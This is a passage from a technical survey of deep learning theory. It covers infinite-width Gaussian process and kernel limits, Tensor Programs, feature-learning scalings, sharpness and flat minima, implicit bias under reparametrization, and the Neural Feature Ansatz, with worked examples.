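The convergence theorems for tame losses cover networks of any fixed size, but they don't determine which function training produces. Theorists can often calculate that function by letting the width go to infinity. The usual claim has two parts. Before training, a random network behaves like a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite list of inputs have a joint normal distribution. During training, the output changes according to a fixed function of two inputs, called a kernel.

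### Both claims in a network with one hidden layer

Take a network with one input $x$ and $n$ hidden ReLU neurons:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\, h_i(x), \qquad h_i(x) = \max(0,\ u_i x)$$

We draw all the weights $u_i$ and $v_i$ independently from a standard normal distribution. For any fixed input, the output is a sum of $n$ independent terms divided by $\sqrt n$. By the central limit theorem, its distribution approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $x^2/2$ as $n$ grows. The covariance between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ is $xx'/2$ if the two inputs have the same sign, and 0 if they have opposite signs, because no neuron is active on both. Radford Neal proved the Gaussian limit for one hidden layer in the 1990s.

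For the second part of the claim, we need the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The tangent kernel $K(x, x')$ multiplies each weight's derivative at $x$ by its derivative at $x'$ and adds up the products. Here that gives

$$K(x, x') = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Big(h_i(x)h_i(x') + v_i^2\,xx'\,\mathbf 1_i\Big)$$

where $\mathbf 1_i$ is 1 if neuron $i$ is active on both inputs and 0 otherwise. This is an average over many neurons, so it approaches a fixed number. For inputs of the same sign the limit is $xx'$, and for opposite signs it is 0.

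A gradient step on an example $x_t$ changes the output at $x$ by $-\eta\,K(x, x_t)\,\chi$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\chi$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Suppose $x_t = 1$, $f(1) = 0.3$ and the target is 1. With squared error, $\chi = 2(0.3 - 1) = -1.4$. At a learning rate of 0.1, $f(1)$ rises by 0.14, $f(2)$ rises by 0.28 and $f(-1)$ stays the same. Each step on this example removes a fifth of the remaining error.

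The rule holds for many steps only if the kernel stays the same while the weights change. In this step, the weight $u_i$ of an active neuron changes by $0.14\,v_i/\sqrt n$, which is $0.0014\,v_i$ at width 10,000. Together, thousands of these small changes alter the output but hardly affect the kernel. Arthur Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that the kernel of a fully connected network stays fixed during training in the infinite-width limit.

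### Narrow layers, fast-growing activations and heavy tails

Both parts of the claim assume that every hidden layer widens. Suppose instead that a wide network narrows to a single linear neuron and then widens again, with the one-hidden-layer network as its second half. The narrow neuron's value $z$ is approximately normal, say with variance 1. Given $z$, the output is normal with variance $z^2/2$, so it varies more when $z$ is farther from zero. Overall, outputs more than three standard deviations from zero are about seven times as common as under a normal distribution. Two outputs computed from the same $z$ are also dependent, with a correlation of 1/4 between their squares.

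*Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes* (Agrawal, Papamarkou and Hinkle, 2020) proves that a network with some narrow layers converges, as its other layers grow wider, to a chain of Gaussian processes, each applied to the output of the one before. The paper notes that many autoencoders (networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it) have a narrow layer by design, as do networks with word embeddings. In its experiments on three datasets, adding a narrow layer could make the limiting model fit the data better.

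The claim also fails if the activation function grows too fast. For $e^{z^2}$, the average square of a neuron's output is infinite, so the central limit theorem doesn't apply. However wide the layer is, the few neurons with the largest values dominate the sum. *Tensor Programs I* (Yang, 2019) allows activation functions bounded by $e^{C|z|^{2-\epsilon} + c}$ for some positive constants $C$, $c$ and $\epsilon$. This excludes $e^{z^2}$ but includes every activation function in common use.

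Convergence to a Gaussian process also requires that the weights not have heavy tails. *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (Hanin, 2021) shows that the weights of fully connected networks needn't be normally distributed, as long as their moments (the averages of their powers) satisfy certain conditions. For heavy-tailed weights, *Infinitely wide limits for deep Stable neural networks* (2023) obtains a different kind of random process, and the scaling needed to reach that limit can depend on the activation function.

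### When the backward pass reuses the forward weights

Reusing weights complicates the proof even where the claim is true. The older argument goes through the layers in order and treats each weight matrix as a fresh random draw. A recurrent network multiplies by the same matrix at every step, so after the first use the matrix is no longer independent of the values it multiplies. Yang proves that the Gaussian limit still holds with this reuse.

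Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, involves another kind of reuse. It sends derivatives backwards through the transposes of the matrices that the forward pass used. Theorists often assumed they could treat these transposes as new random matrices, independent of the originals. This gradient independence assumption simplifies the kernel calculation, and the results usually agree with simulations.

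Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs II*, gives a network for which the assumption is wrong. The input is zero and the first layer's biases are all 1, so the first layer outputs a vector $\mathbf 1$ of $n$ ones. A random matrix $W$, whose entries have variance $1/n$, multiplies this vector. The activation function squares each result, and the output $y$ is the average of the squares:

$$h = W\mathbf 1, \qquad y = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h_i^2$$

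The gradient of $y$ with respect to the first layer's values, multiplied by $n$, is $2W^\top h$. Each entry of $h$ has a standard normal distribution. If $W^\top$ were independent of $h$, each entry of the gradient would be normal with mean 0 and variance 4. But written out, entry $j$ is

$$2\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{k=1}^n W_{ij}W_{ik}$$

The terms with $k = j$ are squares, so they can't cancel. There are $n$ of them and each averages $2/n$, so the true mean is 2.

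The same error appears at width 1, where the output is $w^2x^2$ and its derivative at $x = 1$ is $2w^2$, which is never negative. The assumption replaces this derivative with $2ww'$ for an independent $w'$, which is negative half the time. In the wide network, the mean square of each entry is 8, but the assumption gives 4. If the biases are trainable, the assumption gives only half of their true contribution to the kernel.

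Yang proves that the assumption gives the right kernel if the network's output weights are random with mean zero, independent of all the other weights, and used nowhere else in the network. In the counterexample the output weights all equal $1/n$, so they don't meet this condition. If we replace them with $v_i/\sqrt n$ for independent standard normal $v_i$, the squared terms become multiples of $v_iW_{ij}^2$, which are positive or negative equally often and average to zero.

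*Tensor Programs III* (2020) proves that networks that fail the check can still have a kernel limit, but calculating it requires accounting for the correlation between $W$ and $W^\top$. The check is needed only to rule out cases where ignoring this correlation would give the wrong limit.

### Defining a language instead of listing architectures

For years, each new architecture needed its own proof of the Gaussian limit. Yang instead defines a small language, Netsor, and proves one theorem for every network that someone can write in it. A Netsor program starts with random vectors and random matrices, where the entries of each matrix are independent and normal with variance $\sigma^2/n$. Each line then creates a new vector in one of two main ways:

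1. Multiply an existing vector by one of the matrices.
2. Apply a fixed function to one or more existing vectors, entry by entry.

The theorem shows that, in the limit, the entries of each vector behave like independent draws of a single random variable. If a line applies a function to a vector, we apply the same function to its random variable. If a line multiplies a vector by a matrix, the result's random variable is normal with mean zero. When the same matrix multiplies two vectors, the covariance of the results is $\sigma^2$ times the average product of the two vectors' variables. Results from different matrices are independent.

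A recurrent ReLU network shows how the rules handle reused weights. Suppose the first step's values are standard normal before ReLU, and the network then multiplies by the same matrix $W$ at each step, with $\sigma^2 = 2$ and no further input. ReLU halves the average square and $W$ doubles it, so the values at the second and third steps also have variance 1. Their covariance is twice the product of two ReLU averages:

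$$2 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} = \frac1\pi \approx 0.32$$

With a new matrix at each step, the covariance would be 0.

This language can express many architectures. A skip connection adds two vectors, which counts as applying a function. A convolutional network has one vector for each pixel, with one entry for each channel, and reuses the same matrices at different pixels. The language also covers pooling, graph convolutions, batch normalization and gated recurrent networks. Layer normalization and attention need an extension in which the function may depend on averages over earlier vectors. Another extension adds transposes, so that programs can include backpropagation. *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021) uses this approach to prove that training follows the fixed kernel across architectures.

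Researchers can check whether the theorem covers a network without deciding whether the network is natural. A program may contain any sequence of operations, however strange, but its matrices are random, so a designer can't build an answer into them. The theorem also places conditions on how fast the activation functions grow and how the weights are randomized. The number of operations, the input dimension and the number of inputs must stay fixed as every hidden layer widens.

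These limits can be accurate at realistic widths. Yang ran 100,000 random recurrent networks with 1,000 neurons each on two sentences, and the joint distribution of their final outputs matched the prediction. For four architectures with widths $n$ from 32 to 8,192, the measured kernel's distance from its limit fell as $1/\sqrt n$. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) proves error bounds of this order for every Netsor program whose functions have limited steepness. Quadrupling all the widths halves the bound, but its constant factor depends on the program.

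### Attention with its usual scaling

The result for attention covers a modified version of the architecture. A transformer computes a score for how much one position should draw on another by multiplying two vectors of length $n$ entry by entry and adding up the products. Transformers normally divide this score by $\sqrt n$. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025) point out in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* that the Gaussian limit in Tensor Programs requires dividing by $n$ instead.

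At initialization the sum typically has size $\sqrt n$, so dividing by $n$ sends every score to zero as $n$ grows. At width 1,024, scores that would be 1 and −1 under the usual scaling become about 0.03 and −0.03, and the attention weights change from 88% and 12% to about 52% and 48%. In the limit, the layer gives every position equal weight, so the weights no longer reflect which positions are relevant to each other.

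Sakai and colleagues prove that, with the usual scaling and a fixed number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation), an attention layer's output doesn't become Gaussian as its width goes to infinity. The attention scores remain random however wide the layer is, and the output is Gaussian only if the scores are held fixed. If the number of heads also goes to infinity, the randomness in the scores averages out and the output is Gaussian. But practical transformers have between 1 and 128 heads, far fewer than their width.

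### Scalings that learn features and scalings that don't

In the kernel limit, the hidden activations, or features, stay the same as at random initialization. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) proves that pretraining is then useless for transfer to a new task. If we replace the output layer and train the new one, we do no better than if we had started from random weights, even if we also retrain all the other layers.

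The cause is the network's scaling, not its width. In the one-hidden-layer example, suppose we divide the sum by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$ and multiply the learning rate by $n$. The output then starts near 0, so $\chi$ is about −2 for a target of 1. With a base learning rate of 0.1, one step changes each active neuron's weight $u_i$ by $0.1 \times n \times 2v_i/n = 0.2\,v_i$, regardless of width.

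Yang and Hu classify every way of scaling each layer's multiplier, each layer's initial weights and the learning rate by powers of the width. The table shows four cases for the one-hidden-layer network and the size of the changes after one step in each.

| Output multiplier | Learning rate | Change in the output | Change in the hidden activations | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt n$ | $\eta$ | Constant | $1/\sqrt n$ | Kernel |
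| $1/n$ | $\eta n$ | Constant | Constant | Feature learning |
| $1/\sqrt n$ | $\eta\sqrt n$ | $\sqrt n$ | Constant | Unstable |
| $1/n$ | $\eta$ | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | Trivial |

A scaling is unstable if activations or outputs grow without limit as the network widens, and trivial if training never changes the output in the limit. A range of usable scalings lies between the kernel and feature-learning rows. If the output multiplier is $n^{-a}$ and the learning rate is $\eta n^{2a-1}$, with $a$ between 1/2 and 1, the output changes by an amount that stays constant as the network widens. The hidden activations change in proportion to $n^{a-1}$, which vanishes in the limit unless $a = 1$, so features change only at this edge of the stable range.

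For fully connected networks of any depth, Yang and Hu prove that every stable and nontrivial scaling either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but never both. The proof assumes that the activation function is tanh or a smooth version of ReLU. Some such assumption is necessary, because a linear network in which only the first layer trains both learns features and follows a fixed kernel. Yang and Hu also prove that the output of every feature-learning limit is zero at initialization. A limit that learns features therefore can't start as a nonzero Gaussian process.

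Only one stable scaling, which Yang and Hu call the maximal update parametrization, lets every layer change as much as possible. They computed its infinite-width limit on two tasks, learning word embeddings and recognizing handwritten characters from a few examples. On both, this limit outperformed the kernel limit and finite networks, which approached its performance as they widened. With this scaling, engineers can also tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

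*Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each weight. It must also exclude "unfaithful" scalings, in which the activation function or the optimizer's update rule loses its effect. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) characterizes the maximal update scaling by the size of the weight matrices and their updates. Its result covers every architecture and adaptive optimizer expressible as a tensor program.

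### Excluded learning rates that work in practice

Most practitioners use a standard scaling with a single learning rate for all layers. Yang and Hu prove that under this scaling, the learning rate must shrink at least as fast as $1/n$ as the width $n$ grows to keep the outputs bounded, which puts the network in the kernel regime. But Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* that the best learning rates in practice shrink much more slowly, commonly at about $1/\sqrt n$. For a network 16 times as wide, the theory requires a learning rate at least 16 times smaller, but the best one in practice is typically only about 4 times smaller.

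They trace the difference to the loss function. With squared error, an output of 100 for a target of 1 gives a derivative of 198, so a large output causes an even larger correction. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification and language models, first converts the outputs to probabilities. Its derivative with respect to each output stays between −1 and 1, however large the outputs are.

Haas and colleagues prove that with cross-entropy loss, learning rates between $1/n$ and $1/\sqrt n$ make the outputs diverge as the width $n$ grows, while the loss, gradients and hidden activations remain stable. At $1/\sqrt n$, the hidden layers learn features at every width. Experiments on image classifiers and GPT-style language models were consistent with this. Requiring bounded outputs had therefore excluded the scaling closest to ordinary practice.

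### When depth or training time also grows

The Gaussian limit for recurrent networks assumes that the number of steps stays fixed while the width grows. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (Seleznova, 2026) calculates what happens when both grow, for linear recurrent networks with complex normal weights. In the Gaussian limit, the average squared size of the network's state stays at 1. At width 1,024, the paper's exact formula gives 1.04 after 32 steps, 1.8 after 64 and 9.7 after 96.

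For a recurrent network of width $n$, the approximation generally fails once the number of steps is comparable to $\sqrt n$. In a fully connected feedforward network, which has a new matrix in every layer, it holds until the depth is comparable to $n$. A linear recurrent model that reads 10,000 symbols in sequence would therefore need a width well above 100 million for the approximation to hold. The theory covers only linear networks, but in Seleznova's experiments the signal grew even faster with ReLU.

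Greater depth can also make a limit more accurate. Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, study residual networks, in which each layer adds a small correction to a running total. At initialization, the gradient independence assumption holds with an error of order $1/n$ at any depth. During training, the assumption fails even at infinite width, because each update makes the weights depend on both the forward values and the backward derivatives.

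With a suitable scaling, the resulting correlation contributes about $1/L^2$ per layer, while the main effect of training contributes about $1/L$. Over 100 layers, the correlation adds up to roughly 0.01 and the main effect to roughly 1, so the assumption becomes accurate again in deep networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, Yao and colleagues measured errors consistent with $1/L + 1/n$ after 30 passes through the training data.

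Yang and Hu's classification also assumes that the number of training steps doesn't depend on the width $n$. They mention a simple model that leaves the kernel regime after a number of steps proportional to $\log n$ if the learning rate is large. Even for a million neurons, $\ln n$ is only about 14. The kernel theorems fix a finite set of inputs before the width grows, so they don't cover datasets that grow along with the network.

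The order of the limits can change the result too. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) gives the example of weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero. If training time goes to infinity before the decay goes to zero, training first minimizes the loss and then moves towards the smallest weights that keep the loss at its minimum. If the decay goes to zero first, while training time is fixed, it has no effect.

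Other researchers keep the width finite and calculate corrections to the Gaussian limit, as Wu and colleagues do with cumulants for networks before training. For trained networks, first-order corrections may miss the effect of feature learning. *Lecture notes* (2026), on the path from Gaussian processes to feature learning, cites a result for deep linear networks in which feature learning affects the error on new data only through second-order or higher corrections.

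## Claims about flat minima and other quantities measured on the weights

The theory of very wide networks is meant to predict what training will produce. Other claims about networks are based on a number or matrix computed from the trained weights, and don't require a map from the network's states to the steps of an algorithm. The best-known of these is that a network generalizes, meaning it does well on new data, if training ends at a flat minimum of the loss.

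The intuition is that the loss on new data is a slightly shifted version of the training loss. A small shift hardly changes the loss in a wide valley but can raise it a lot in a narrow one. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave a second argument in the 1990s. At a flat minimum we can round the weights heavily without changing the loss much, so the network has a short description, which suggests that it hasn't simply memorized its data.

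Researchers usually measure flatness with the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. If we move a distance $t$ from a minimum along a unit vector $u$, the loss rises by about $\tfrac12 t^2\, u^\top H u$. Sharpness means either the largest eigenvalue of $H$, which is the curvature in the steepest direction, or the trace of $H$, which is the sum of its eigenvalues.

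### Rescaling a network without changing its function

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that anyone can change these numbers without changing the network's function. Two weights are enough to see how. Take the network $f(x) = v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ and a single training example with $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. For positive $w$, half the squared error is

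$$L = \tfrac12(vw - 1)^2$$

The loss is zero wherever $vw = 1$. At those points the Hessian and its largest eigenvalue are

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} v^2 & vw \\ vw & w^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = v^2 + w^2$$

Multiplying $w$ by 10 and dividing $v$ by 10 leaves the function unchanged, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. But the curvature rises from 2 to 100.01.

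| $w$ | $v$ | Function for positive $x$ | Largest curvature | Output at $x = 1$ if $v$ rises by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $x$ | 2 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | $x$ | 100.01 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | $x$ | 10,000.0001 | 2.00 |

Dinh and colleagues prove that the same rescaling works at any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, as long as the Hessian isn't zero. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many of the curvatures large at once, and the number it misses is at most the number of weights in the smallest layer.

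Other definitions of flatness fail too. One uses the volume of the connected region around the minimum where the loss stays below some threshold. In the example, the loss is below 0.005 when $vw$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. This region is a band of height $0.2/w$ along the curve $v = 1/w$. Its area between $w = 1$ and $w = W$ is $0.2 \ln W$, which grows without limit, so every minimum is infinitely flat under this definition. Another definition uses the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. Rescaling can shrink one layer until the point where the whole layer is zero, and the network outputs a constant, lies within that distance. Dinh and colleagues found no such problem when the highest loss is taken only over a random subspace of the weights.

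Curvature also depends on how we parameterize the weights. If we replace a weight by 10 times a new parameter, the curvature in that parameter is 100 times as large. Weight normalization, a common technique, writes a vector of weights as a length times a direction and stores the direction as a vector of any length. Rescaling that vector doesn't change what the network computes, but it can make the minimum as flat or as sharp in those parameters as we like.

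### What the counterexample leaves standing

Rescaling refutes the claim that the flatter of any two networks generalizes better, because for any network there is an equally good one that is much sharper. The claim that the flattest networks generalize could still be true. In the example, the curvature can't go below 2, and nothing so far shows that a bad network can be among the flattest.

Rescaled networks also don't refute a claim limited to the networks that training finds. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) calls such counterexamples pathological and argues that sharpness and test error are strongly correlated in practice. One reason to expect training to avoid rescaled networks is that gradient descent can't settle stably at a minimum that is too sharp, as *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) explains. Near a minimum with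 curvature $\lambda$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum in the steepest direction by $1 - \eta\lambda$. At a learning rate of 0.1, this factor is 0.8 for the original network, so training closes in on the minimum. For the network with $w = 10$, the factor is about −9, so each step overshoots and lands about nine times as far away on the other side.

That protection depends on the learning rate and the starting weights. At a learning rate of 0.01, the factor for the rescaled network is close to zero, and training settles there almost at once. With very small steps, training on this example keeps $w^2 - v^2$ constant, so if it starts at $w = 10$ and $v = 0$, it ends almost exactly at $w = 10$ and $v = 0.1$. Anyone making the claim about networks found in practice therefore has to specify which training runs it covers.

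### Measures that ignore rescaling

A second reply is to change the measure. Adaptive sharpness, which Jungmin Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, disturbs each weight in proportion to its own size. For small disturbances around a minimum, this amounts to multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two weights it refers to. In the example every entry becomes $(vw)^2 = 1$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} v^2 \cdot w^2 & vw \cdot wv \\ vw \cdot wv & w^2 \cdot v^2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

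The largest eigenvalue is now 2 for all three networks in the table.

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) checks that the main rescalings in residual networks and vision transformers (transformers for images) also leave adaptive sharpness unchanged. But once a classifier gets all its training examples right, making its outputs larger lowers both the usual loss and the adaptive sharpness towards zero without changing the predicted classes. Dividing the outputs by their standard deviation before computing the loss prevents this.

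*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) aims for a measure of sharpness that is invariant under every smooth way of rewriting the weights, not just rescaling. It measures the size of a change to the weights by how much the network's predicted probabilities change. The invariance is exact in theory, but the estimate computed in practice is only approximately invariant.

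### How well sharpness predicts generalization

Invariance removes the counterexample, but it doesn't ensure that sharpness predicts test error. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates closely with test error, and a weak one, that the flattest models have low test error even if some sharp ones do too. They used a rank correlation that is 1 if sharpness and test error rank the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if the two are unrelated.

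The first test used 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Another test used 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. On one set of unusual sentences, the copies' errors ranged from about 45% to 95%, but their correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

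The most surprising results came from 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. The flatter versions consistently did worse on sketches and other unfamiliar kinds of images. Andriushchenko and colleagues point to the learning rate. Higher rates tend to produce flatter networks, which often generalize better when trained from random weights. But in fine-tuning, a high rate damages the pretrained features that help the model with unfamiliar images.

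They also trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers on the small images of CIFAR-10, to rule out model type and dataset size as explanations. Sharpness predicted test error well among residual networks that used the same data augmentation. Across all residual networks, the correlation fell to 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalized the outputs. For vision transformers, it was as low as −0.68. None of their tests supported even the weak hypothesis.

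They then show why no single measure can work everywhere. In a diagonal linear network, each coefficient of a linear function is a product of two weights, $\beta_i = u_i v_i$. With a suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' sizes, while worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest of them. The coefficients (3, 0, 0) are therefore flatter than (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) by the average measure (3 against 4.5) but sharper by the worst-case measure (3 against 1.5). The average measure is the better guide if the true function depends on few inputs, and the worst-case measure is better if it depends on all of them about equally. Choosing the right measure therefore requires knowing something about the data that we were hoping to learn.

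More recent work hasn't settled whether sharpness predicts generalization. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness* reports that its measure tracks generalization across optimizers, batch sizes and learning rates on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, where ordinary sharpness does not. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another measure and also reports a strong correlation with generalization. But *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) finds that regularized models, which generalize better, often end at sharper minima, and suggests that the right amount of sharpness depends on how complex the learned function needs to be. Earlier measures also looked best on small image datasets, so the two positive results would be more convincing if they held on the transformers where adaptive sharpness failed.

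### Adding a bias reverses the result

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, study the claim that the flattest networks generalize, which the rescaling argument does not refute. Their inputs are lists of $d$ values, each +1 or −1, and the target is $x_1x_2$, the parity of the first two values. They compare four versions of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, each trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which is designed to lower the highest loss near the current weights. They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

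| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Does SAM generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias in the first layer | Yes | Yes |
| With a bias | No | No |
| With a bias and simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| With a bias and simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

The first two networks differ only in the bias. With a bias, a neuron can respond to a single training example $x_i$:

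$$\max(0,\ x_i \cdot x - d + 1)$$

A network with one such neuron per training example is the same kind of lookup table that refuted the earliest claims about learning. It fits the training data perfectly and outputs 0 on every other input.

This table is also as flat as any solution can be. When a network fits every example exactly, the trace is twice the average squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. Suppose an example activates one neuron, which outputs $c$ and has an output weight of $\pm 1/c$. The squared length is then

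$$\frac{d+1}{c^2} + c^2$$

Its smallest value is $2\sqrt{d+1}$, and Wen and colleagues prove that no solution of any form has a smaller one. With 30 inputs, the smallest possible trace is therefore $4\sqrt{31} \approx 22.3$. The lookup table reaches this minimum with the right $c$, and so does a network with four neurons of the form $\max(0,\ \pm x_1 \pm x_2 - 1)$, which computes $x_1x_2$ correctly on every input. The two networks are equally sharp, even though the lookup table has learned nothing beyond its examples.

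Without a bias, a neuron that is active on $x$ is inactive on $-x$, so apart from ties it is active on half of all inputs. Given enough examples, it can't be active on only one of them. Wen and colleagues prove that, for networks without biases, the flattest solutions have small weights overall, and about $d \log d$ examples are enough for all of them to generalize. A bias has the same effect as an extra input that is always 1, so adding a constant column to the data could reverse the result just as adding a bias does.

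In experiments with 30 inputs and 100 training examples, SAM behaved as the theory suggests for the first two networks. When the network had a bias, SAM reached a much flatter minimum than ordinary gradient descent with weight decay but did much worse on new data, and its test performance declined late in training.

The fourth network, an exception to the pattern, uses simplified layer normalization, which divides the hidden neurons' values by their overall length. Some of its flattest solutions only memorize the training data, but SAM found ones that generalized almost perfectly. Something other than low sharpness must have led SAM to them, and Wen and colleagues don't know what. A theorem that all the flattest solutions generalize would be false for this network because some only memorize, so it couldn't account for SAM's success.

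*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, 2025) proves that flatness implies generalization for two-layer ReLU networks in two natural settings. But the guarantee weakens exponentially as the input dimension grows, and no better guarantee is possible. The worst cases again contain neurons that rarely activate and have large weights. Weight decay favours networks with small weights, which don't have this problem.

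### Changing what training prefers by rewriting the weights

When many settings of the weights fit the data, theorists call the tendency of training to reach a particular one its implicit bias. A common claim is that gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. This is true for a linear model whose weights start at zero, but training can reach a different solution if the same model is written with different parameters.

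Suppose a linear model has two weights and one training example, which requires $2w_1 + w_2 = 2$. We can train $w_1$ and $w_2$ directly, or write each as $w_i = x_i^2$ and train $x_1$ and $x_2$ instead. With very small steps, the results are:

| What we train | Starting value of each $w_i$ | Final $(w_1, w_2)$ | Output on the new input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ | 0.0001 | (0.80, 0.40) | 0.40 |
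| $x$, with $w = x^2$ | 0.0001 | (0.995, 0.010) | 0.010 |
| $x$, with $w = x^2$ | 1 | (0.61, 0.78) | 0.78 |

All three fit the example exactly. Direct training adds to the weights in proportion to the input (2, 1). Training $x$ multiplies each weight by a factor instead, so from a small start the weight with the larger input pulls far ahead. If each weight starts at $c$, this second kind of training ends at the solution that minimizes

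$$R(w) = \sum_i w_i\left(\ln\frac{w_i}{c} - 1\right)$$

For very small $c$, this is nearly the same as minimizing the sum of the weights, which favours solutions with many zeros.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, generalize this example. They consider any rewriting $w = G(x)$ that is regular and commuting. Commuting means that following the gradient of one weight and then that of another leads to the same place in either order, as it does when each weight has its own separate parameters. Under mild further conditions, gradient flow on $x$ then makes $w$ follow a mirror flow:

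$$\frac{d}{dt}\nabla R(w) = -\nabla L(w)$$

The convex function $R$ depends on the rewriting and the starting point, but not on the loss. If a linear model trained this way converges to a perfect fit, that fit has the smallest $R$ of all perfect fits.

Conversely, for every $R$ in a broad class of convex functions (the Legendre functions), some commuting rewriting of the weights makes gradient flow follow the corresponding mirror flow. A designer can therefore choose which solutions training should favor, then find a way of writing the weights that produces that preference. A claim about which solutions gradient descent favors has to specify how the weights are written and where they start, even when the model computes only linear functions.

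The commuting condition makes the theory exact but excludes some ordinary networks. A two-layer linear network, which multiplies two matrices as $UV^\top$, doesn't satisfy the condition. For the closely related form $UU^\top$, Li and colleagues prove that no choice of $R$ describes gradient flow in general.

### The Neural Feature Ansatz

The same problems affect a recent conjecture about the weights of the first layer. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) proposed that networks learn by giving each feature of the input a weight in proportion to its influence on the predictions. The precise version is the Neural Feature Ansatz ("ansatz" here means an educated guess). For a trained network $f$ with first-layer weights $W_1$ and training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it states that for some power $\alpha > 0$,

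$$W_1^\top W_1 \propto A^\alpha, \qquad A = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top$$

The diagonal of $W_1^\top W_1$ gives the total squared weight on each input. The diagonal of $A$ gives the average squared effect that a small change in each input has on the output. Experimenters have found close agreement between the two in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers. But *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) notes that the agreement is usually imperfect and varies with the starting weights, architecture, data and training procedure.

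*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves the ansatz for linear networks with $L$ layers under gradient flow, with $\alpha = 1/L$. The starting weights must be balanced, which in the two-weight example means $w^2 = v^2$. A network with one neuron per layer shows why the exponent is $1/L$. With three layers and a weight of 2 in each, the slope is $2^3 = 8$, so $A = 8^2 = 64$, and $W_1^\top W_1 = 2^2 = 4 = 64^{1/3}$. If the weights start unbalanced, weight decay removes the imbalance exponentially fast, and the formula becomes accurate as training continues.

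With ReLU it can fail even for a perfect fit. Suppose the target is $\max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2)$, the inputs fall equally often in each of the four quadrants, and the network has two hidden neurons without biases. To match the target's corners, one neuron must respond only to $x_1$ and the other only to $x_2$. This gives

$$W_1^\top W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

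with $A$ computed for a large sample. The off-diagonal entries of $A$ are positive because both inputs affect the output in a quarter of the cases. They stay positive in every power of $A$, while those of $W_1^\top W_1$ are 0. Rescaling the neurons changes only the diagonal, so it doesn't help.

Tansley and colleagues also show how to make the formula hold. Adding a third neuron that receives $x_1 + x_2$ and has an output weight of zero doesn't change the function, but $W_1^\top W_1$ becomes $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$, and the Ansatz holds exactly with $\alpha = 1$. Whether the Ansatz holds for a function can therefore depend on a neuron that doesn't affect the function's output. Weight decay would shrink such a neuron's incoming weights, so training with weight decay wouldn't end at these weights.

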